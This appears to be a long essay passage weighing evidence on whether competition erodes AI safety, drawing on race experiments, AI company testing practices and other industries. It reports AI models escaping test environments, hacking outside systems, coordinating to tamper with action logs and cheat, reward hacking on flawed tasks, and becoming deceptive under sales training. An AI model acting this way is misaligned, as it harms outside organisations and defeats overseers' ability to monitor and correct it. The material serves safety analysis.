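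Companies may also train a model on commercial results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers, voters or online attention in simulations. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. A company could therefore unintentionally make a careful adviser less careful.

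Harmful behaviour isn't always an advantage, however. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models competed as investors in internet memes, some of them harmful, and the ethical agents finished higher overall. But the penalty when moderators removed a harmful meme didn't deter agents, which kept choosing such memes at a high rate.

Short games may also miss problems that take time to appear. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested models on economic decisions under several kinds of pressure and found that models that obeyed safety rules at first didn't always keep obeying them.

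### Role-played races

Role-playing exercises allow negotiation, spying and secret projects, which the simple race game leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the governments and technology companies of the United States and China. Each turn, they decide what to research and which policies to pursue, and can keep some of these decisions secret.

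The company teams often told governments how important safety was but left their own safety work until late in the game. In almost every session, the facilitator offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, so ignorance doesn't explain these choices.

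In a few sessions, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

These sessions capture more of the complexity of real decisions than the other experiments, but they are weaker as measurements. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, which makes the racing partly a product of the rules. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had little time left to benefit from waiting.

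### Measuring the effect of competition

None of these AI race experiments compared people who had a rival with people who didn't. Domingos and Han changed the risk but kept the rival and the prize the same, so they can't tell how many participants would have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, for the higher round payments or because losing £2 didn't worry them.

Their game also leaves out the externality at the centre of the problem, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. People might be more or less careful with another person's money than with their own £2. Two strangers playing for a few minutes also have no staff, investors or regulators to answer to.

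The best evidence on competition itself comes from *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), which tested how competition affects moral behaviour in general. The study asked 45 research teams each to design an experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments. Most of the designs measured cheating, generosity or gifts to charity. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied so much between designs that competition would be expected to improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten.

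A better test of AI races could keep Domingos and Han's game but change how participants win the prize. Every participant would earn 1 point for a Safe round and 2 for an Unsafe one, whatever the other person did. In one condition, the participant with more steps would win the 100-point prize. In the other, a coin toss would decide the winner, so speed would not help a participant win. The winner would face the same risk of a setback as before.

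With a 60% maximum risk and nine rounds, a participant in the coin-toss condition would earn an average of 59 points by always choosing Safe and about 33 by always choosing Unsafe. The rate of Unsafe choices in this condition would show how much people gamble without a race. The extra Unsafe choices in the other condition would measure the effect of competing for the prize.

Researchers could also vary how much of the prize depends on finishing first. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) similarly varied how much firms earned when they were level. Stronger competition made level firms invest more in research and firms that were behind invest less. Random head starts, like those Kassab and Xie used, would show whether falling behind makes people take more risks. To isolate the effect of a rival's last move, researchers could have participants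 play against a computer that they know is choosing at random.

The experiment would need many more participants than Domingos and Han had. If the effect were as small as the average that Huber and colleagues found, each condition would need about 2,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect could well be larger, because speed wins the prize directly in this game.

In half of the races, a setback could take money from a bystander instead of the winner. If competition also raised the rate of Unsafe choices in those races, that would be direct evidence that competition makes people more willing to endanger others.

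## What AI companies have done under competition

Real AI companies have the staff, customers and investors that the experiments left out. But they always have rivals, so nobody can observe how the same company would behave without competition. A company may rush a model because it fears a competitor, believes the model is harmless, wants to save money, is badly run, or has investors who expect a launch.

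### Time for testing

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to keep to the date.

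Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned that same month and later moved to Anthropic. Windows Central reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety, which he thought had become a lower priority than "shiny products".

A second report on testing times, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test new models, with fewer resources than before. They attributed the change to OpenAI's effort to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing lasted six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3.

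OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster. This is partly plausible, because the company had already saved months of alignment work by reusing data and code, which doesn't require lowering standards. But automation doesn't explain why the testers thought the work had become less thorough.

The timing is more consistent with competitive pressure. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's success drew the largest technology companies into the market. It released o3 when several of those companies had competing products. But OpenAI's size, investors and testing methods also changed over those years, and the sources who blamed competitors were anonymous.

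### Safety reports that came late

In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in an early version it described as experimental, and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside the company could see the results at launch.

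A late safety report doesn't show that the tests were late or poor. Customers rarely pay for safety documentation, so a company without competitors might neglect it too. Competition adds a reason to launch before writing the report, particularly for a company trying to catch up, as both Google and xAI were. Neither case shows which of these reasons mattered.

By late 2026, companies were releasing new models much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A company can test several models at once, so each model may have been tested for longer than the roughly two weeks between releases.

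AI has also sped up AI development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. A company could therefore release more models without taking less care over each, if its safety checks sped up as much as its coding.

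### Use inside the company

Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warn that outsiders can see little of this use and that existing reporting rules don't adequately cover it.

Two of the co-authors, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI, went further at a briefing in Washington on September 29. According to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Chan told journalists that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing and ran without internal safeguards. He thought this was "potentially a factor" in recent accidents but didn't name one.

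A company testing whether a model can hack has to switch off the filters that would block the attempt, so the missing safeguards are not necessarily a sign of haste. Anthropic calls switching off filters standard practice for cybersecurity tests. It is safe only if the test environment is sealed and someone is watching, and the companies fell short on those precautions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools. The broader monitoring it has since introduced requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A company short of computing power would be tempted to skip this monitoring even if it had no competitors, and competition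 adds to the temptation because the same computing power could go towards overtaking rivals.

Companies can be more careful than this when they use models internally. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model designed to work on problems for long periods, after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The model had been valuable to OpenAI, which credits it with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company later let staff use the model again on a limited basis.

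### Tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

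Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an explanation unrelated to rivals. According to 杨, he admitted that the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but hadn't used them on this test because it had underestimated the system. By this account, the company sincerely but wrongly believed the risk was low. Competition may still have contributed, since a company in a hurry has less time to discover its mistakes.

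The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. A testing firm's environment had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic, and the models' instructions described everything as a simulation. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

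Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that read only a sample of its records, as Anthropic mostly did, could easily have missed them all. But checking whether a test environment has an internet connection takes little time compared with training a model. Skipping that check would hardly have helped Anthropic get ahead of its competitors, so poor management is a simpler explanation than competitive pressure.

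Other companies had similar accidents. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes Meta's August disclosure that one of its models had hacked an outside system, again after an independent testing company made a configuration error. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a separate accident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

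Too many organisations were involved for one badly run company to be the whole explanation. The companies share competitive pressure, but their models also all improved rapidly at hacking, which made testing arrangements designed for weaker systems unsafe. The British institute, which doesn't sell AI models and had no rival to beat, also had an accident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best evidence that speed contributed. Models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive a reward for success. If a task has a flaw, a model can earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than its systems could check them. When it stopped to review them, it flagged problems in over 10%.

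Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it had failed to remove contributed to its real accidents, though it doesn't consider them the only cause.

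This links hurry to danger through a mechanism that Anthropic could test, but it doesn't show that competition caused the hurry. More training tasks make a better model, which a monopolist would also want. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it produced tasks faster than it checked them.

### Cases of restraint

Companies have also held models back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, releasing larger versions in stages until the full one came out in November. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and gave up a head start by using it for safety research rather than selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

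More recently, Anthropic has sold Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking while giving partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards. A limited release like this lowers the risk of misuse, but it can also suit a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone, so it is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a halt in training.

In 2026 both companies halted or reversed some of their work:

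| Company | What it stopped or reversed | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview, after signs of cheating | February | Three days of training undone |
| Anthropic | All changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | Still on hold on August 18 |
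| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Until October 1 |

Anthropic took its first two steps before any public accident. In April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Those choices put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, and no outsider was demanding them at the time.

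OpenAI's August pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI confirms the two-week halt and the hold on its largest training run, but it continued smaller-scale training and testing. It acted because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, the policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so the pause partly fulfilled an earlier promise.

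Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's pause, Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", in part to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

OpenAI put its largest training run on hold while it trailed Anthropic on revenue. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $40 billion, against more than $65 billion for Anthropic, and quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the company's research had fallen behind where it wanted to be. In the simplest race models, the trailing team takes the fewest precautions. OpenAI's decision counts against the view that competition leaves a company no choice.

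Altman told *TIME* that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". But he had other reasons to slow down. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have set it back more than two weeks of training. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* points out that Altman's remarks about slowing down appeared on the same day as a *Wall Street Journal* story about OpenAI's weaker financial prospects. The timing makes saving money a possible motive, but a weak one, because OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and a company trying to save money would be unlikely to start by adopting them.

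Anthropic stopped some of its own training in the same weeks, so neither company lost much ground to the other. This is consistent with a stag hunt in which each player expects the other to be careful. It is also consistent with two companies having similar accidents and reacting separately, which is closer to how the companies describe it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If so, competition both encouraged restraint and limited it. A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its test records, which is consistent with this explanation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that one-off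 decisions were no substitute for predictable slowdowns that others can verify.

OpenAI's next halt followed an incident on September 2, when an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning on October 1 with tighter controls, and that it had by then told or was telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Later that month, outside evaluators still found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the pauses had delayed the company by only weeks.

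### What insiders say

Several people who worked at these companies blame them for moving too fast, including Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of this in September 2026. Among Anthropic's leaders, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

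David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

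Insiders know things that outsiders cannot, such as which tests a company dropped and who objected, but they are less reliable on causes. An insider who complains of a broken culture is criticizing management, and the same problem might exist in a company with no competitors. If many safety-minded employees follow Bengio's advice, there will also be fewer insiders to notice or report the next shortcut.

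Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he describes employees with "conflicted feelings" who keep asking one another whether they should stop. He has gone back, at their invitation, to give them talks on safety. Indifference to danger doesn't seem to be the main problem among the people he met.

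These sources all have an interest in how people see the events. People who resign want to justify the decision, and some go on to work for a rival or for an organisation that warns about AI. The companies want to look responsible to customers and investors, and blaming competition also suits them because it makes their haste look forced. Anthropic first described its accidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. A month later, it described them as a security failure together with two alignment problems. The second account is less flattering, which is some reason to trust it more.

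### What 272 experts expected

Experts outside the companies also regard competition as dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 of them, conducted in late 2025. The experts rated risks and gave their reasons over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

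One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that this would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new. Its average severity, 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to about 7%.

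Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses could count as a catastrophe here, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of human extinction. The precautions were also vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 16.6% to 7% therefore shows that experts think the risk can be reduced, but not which policies they had in mind.

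Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study competitive dynamics may be unusually worried about them. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study's definition of this risk also assumes that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. The study measures how much harm experts expect from a race, so it isn't evidence that rivalry caused any particular shortcut.

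### How to isolate the effect of rivalry

Pressure from investors is the hardest to separate from pressure from rivals. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. Investors who have paid that much want rapid growth even from a company without rivals. But they also compare companies, and may take a delay they would forgive in a monopolist as a sign that a company is losing to a strong competitor.

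A useful comparison would hold the company and its investors fixed and vary only the pressure from rivals. Competitors usually keep their launch dates secret, so a surprise release by one company puts pressure on another without changing how dangerous the second company's own model is. Researchers could see what happens to tests already under way at the second company.

Suppose a company plans 30 days of testing for each of 20 similar models, and a rival unexpectedly releases a better model while ten of them are being tested. If those ten get 18 days of testing on average and the other ten get 28, the ten-day difference is an estimate of the effect of rivalry, because the company's carelessness, budget and usual beliefs about risk would affect both groups alike. Something else would have to explain why the undisturbed group still got two days less than planned.

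Several things could make the comparison misleading. Companies may launch at similar times because new chips reached them all at once. A company may also learn from a rival's release that such models are safer than it had thought, which would be a good reason to test less. Researchers would need to know which tests the company dropped as well as how many days it saved, since skipping one test for dangerous abilities matters more than skipping ten days of repeated checks. And a company that always expects a surprise may plan short tests from the start, so the comparison would underestimate the effect.

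The necessary records would include the original testing plan, every later change to it, and the reasons managers gave at the time. Companies hold these records and have little reason to publish them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments and independent auditors receive standardised reports on how companies decide to expand internal use of their systems. If those reports included dated testing plans, an auditor could compare the original plan with later versions without revealing a company's secrets to its rivals.

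## Competition and safety in other industries

AI companies rarely publish the records that would show how rivalry affects their testing, but some other fields do. Researchers have used records from those fields to study three ways competition could lower safety or quality. People may hurry to finish first, customers may reward a firm for being lax, and low profits may leave less money for precautions.

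### Hurrying to be first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether racing lowers quality. A team that works longer gets a better structure but runs a greater risk that someone else publishes first. Important proteins attract more teams, so Hill and Stein predicted that work on the most important ones would be the most rushed.

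They estimated each protein's importance from facts scientists knew before starting work on it, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Teams also finished their work on these proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

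This gap is between important and unimportant proteins, so it might exist because important proteins are harder to work on rather than because they are more contested. However, controlling for complexity hardly changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the gap, quality should have fallen just as much when these groups worked on important proteins, but it fell less.

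The two economists also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The experiment isolates the effect of competition better than the archive data can, but it measures what researchers said they would do rather than what they did in the laboratory.

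Later teams usually recovered the lost quality by repeating the work, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Rushing an AI system would be similarly wasteful if its faults could be repaired, but much worse if they could not.

### Customers who want leniency

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The repair work they took elsewhere was worth far more than the test fee, which was $11 in most of the state.

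Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing inspection, after controls for the car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, this rise is equivalent to passing about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

Several comparisons suggest that garages with more competition passed more cars because they cheated to keep customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other garages were near. Competition was also associated with higher pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier, but made almost no difference for newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by resetting the car's computer, which then has to repeat its internal checks. The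 older cars were easier to pass dishonestly because they could pass with two of these checks incomplete, while newer cars could pass with only one.

New garages responded to each nearby competitor about four times as strongly as established garages did. The new garages had few loyal customers, and 40% closed within a year. A new AI company trying to win customers from established rivals might feel a similar temptation.

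However, competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Audits didn't eliminate the cheating either. New York's inspectors audited every garage at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The drivers got what they wanted, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say. AI developers could create the same arrangement by choosing and paying their own safety auditors, because an auditor known to be strict might lose business to a lenient one. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar case in finance, where credit ratings rose after a third agency began competing for the companies that paid to be rated.

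### Less money for precautions

An airline that is short of money may postpone maintenance or train its crews less. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records from 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to test whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. Rose compared each airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, with its accident rate the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

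This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The link between profits and accidents became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may have watched the largest airlines more closely.

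Competition can reduce profits, but Rose didn't measure competition itself. The US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which let airlines compete much more freely, and Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. The study is therefore better evidence about AI companies in financial trouble than about AI companies with many rivals. A rich company with many rivals might take more care than a struggling company with only one.

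### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry, while trying to save money and please its customers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the causes of the crashes.

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 with new engines that would use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told staff the next month that the company would probably respond with an entirely new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst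 estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The larger engines affected the aircraft's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, although a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In both crashes, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

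Boeing managers working on the 737 MAX kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one electronics testing programme. Boeing also decided that pilots who flew the older 737 shouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, which would save its customers money. It rejected a backup speed indicator partly because of the cost and partly because the indicator might have required such training. Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring closer scrutiny from the regulator and more training.

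The inquiry studied a single failure and didn't compare Boeing with Airbus, which was competing for the same orders. It also describes causes other than rivalry, which might have led a monopolist to make the same mistakes. Employees said that financial goals had displaced engineering ones after a merger in 1997, and the regulator had let Boeing's own staff approve much of the company's work.

Competition from Airbus did change one important decision. Boeing had intended to build a new aircraft, but dropped that plan when it was about to lose a major customer to Airbus. Nobody knows whether the new aircraft would have been safer. Boeing's 787 was a new design, and authorities around the world grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires.

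### When markets reward safety

The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, well over twice the estimated $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Fear of such a loss gives firms a strong reason to build safe products. Buyers also prefer products that work, and competition often pushes firms to provide them. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock, but also cite the opposite result for other retailers.

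Air travel is the most encouraging example. Rose's figures show that accident rates fell by about 7% a year between 1957 and 1986, after allowing for changes in the length and type of flights. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before the 1978 deregulation and 3.8 a year after it. Its author and the economist William Shughart found no harmful effect of deregulation on safety between 1964 and 1986.

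This is good evidence that competition needn't make an industry more dangerous, but it doesn't show that competition made flying safer. A rate that falls by 7% a year halves in about ten years, so a continuing trend could explain the drop in accidents even if deregulation had no effect. The government also kept its safety rules when it stopped controlling fares, and the same regulator inspected all the airlines while they competed on price.

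Airlines seldom compete openly on safety. Ian Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, argues that in theory they would do best to offer different levels of safety, as hotels offer different levels of comfort. In practice, market failures leave the mainstream airlines about equally safe. Passengers' choice of the safest airline therefore probably explains little of the improvement in airline safety.

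In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that buyers' safety concerns already slow the use of AI where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine. A hospital that would be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis has good reason to wait until it has good evidence that a system is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom have been common in industry, and they credit regulation with ending many of them by making firms bear the cost of poor safety.

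This argument is strongest where a system's mistakes would harm its user. It is weaker for AI companies' use of their own models, which does not depend on persuading a cautious buyer and has grown very quickly at Anthropic.

### Market demand, liability and regulation

Askell and colleagues identify three forces that make companies invest in safety: market demand, liability and regulation. Market demand encourages safety when customers pay more for safe products or stop buying from a careless company. Under liability law, a company must compensate the people it harms, including people who never bought anything from it. Regulators set safety standards and punish companies that fall below them, even if no one has been harmed yet.

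All three act on airlines, but each can fail. Boeing got little warning from market demand after the first crash. Its shares rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 nine days before the second. Regulation also failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the US regulator did not have a complete picture of MCAS until it reviewed the software after the first crash. In the last draft of that review, a month before the second crash, the regulator concluded that nothing needed correction.

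How well these forces would work for transformative AI depends on who can see the danger, who can claim compensation, whether the company can pay it, and whether anyone could recover from a failure and try again.

Customers can switch to a competitor when they notice an AI system inventing facts or deleting their files, but they can't notice a defect that is very rare or stays hidden until the system has real power. They may also accept a danger they can see if it falls on someone else. Some customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, just as some drivers prefer an inspection garage that fails fewer cars.

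People harmed by AI may find it harder to win compensation than airline passengers do. A passenger has a contract with the airline, and after a crash everyone knows which airline was responsible. A person who caught an engineered virus would have no contract with the company whose model helped to design it. To win compensation, they would have to find out that a model was involved, identify it and prove that it made a difference. Victims of smaller accidents may not even know that they have a claim, like the organisations that hadn't noticed Claude models in their systems.

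Boeing survived its $19 billion loss, but an AI disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could eliminate a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The precaution is worth $200 billion to the world but only $10 billion to the company, because the company can lose only the $1 trillion it owns. It would therefore refuse to spend more than $10 billion. Proposals for stricter liability have to deal with this gap, for instance by requiring insurance, but insurers also have limited funds, and they have no past disasters from which to calculate a price.

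Airline accidents have given investigators many chances to find causes and correct them. Rose's data contain nearly 1,000 accidents, about 120 of them fatal. US airlines in the early 1980s also reported almost 30 less serious incidents for every accident, and these could serve as warnings. AI companies have started to learn this way too, changing their testing after the break-ins of 2026. But small failures warn of a large one only if they have the same causes. An AI system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would give no such warning, and people might not survive to investigate.

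### Which AI risks resemble aviation

The answers differ so much between kinds of harm that a single comparison with aviation would be misleading:

| Kind of harm | Can buyers see it? | Can victims make a claim? | Can the company pay? | Can people learn from the first case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or lost data for a customer | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A break-in at another organisation | Sometimes | Yes, if they discover it | Usually | Yes |
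| Help with making a pandemic virus | Rarely | Only with great difficulty | No | Yes, but at a terrible cost |
| Permanent loss of control over a powerful system | No | No | No | Probably not |

Unreliable AI products and most break-ins resemble aviation accidents in that the harm is limited, somebody usually notices it, and the company can pay for it. Competition for customers may well improve safety in these cases, especially if a regulator sets a minimum standard and victims learn what happened to them. The race to the top that some AI companies hope for is most plausible here.

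Unlike in aviation, market demand and liability give an AI company far too little reason to prevent an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. A good record on ordinary reliability would be weak evidence that either risk was low. A company could win customers by fixing the faults they notice while the risk of a much larger failure grew.

### When firms can cooperate

Where market demand and liability are too weak to protect the public, companies could still do so by agreeing to be careful. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely. Each condition corresponds to a number in the stag hunt between Firm A and Firm B, where a firm should be careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful is above one half.

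| Condition | What it means | Example of a change | Chance needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to be careful | The expected chance rises from 40% to 60% | Still one half, but the firm now exceeds it |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | 3 becomes 4 | One third |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | One third |
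| Low advantage | Being fast alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 | One third |
| Shared downside | Both suffer more when both are fast | 1 becomes 0.5 | One third |

AI companies meet some of these conditions better than others. Trust is hard to build while they can't see one another's internal models. Exposure is low for a company with a long lead or a small alignment tax, and high for one in a close race. The advantage of moving fast while rivals are careful is small if they can quickly copy the result, but it could be very large if the first company to build transformative AI gains lasting power.

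AI developers may share more of the harm from one another's accidents than aircraft makers do. When authorities grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, Airbus could keep selling its own aircraft, but a catastrophe from transformative AI would hurt every developer, whichever one caused it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate on the risks that markets handle worst, though only those that believe in the danger will do so.

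## Companies' promises to hold back, alone and together

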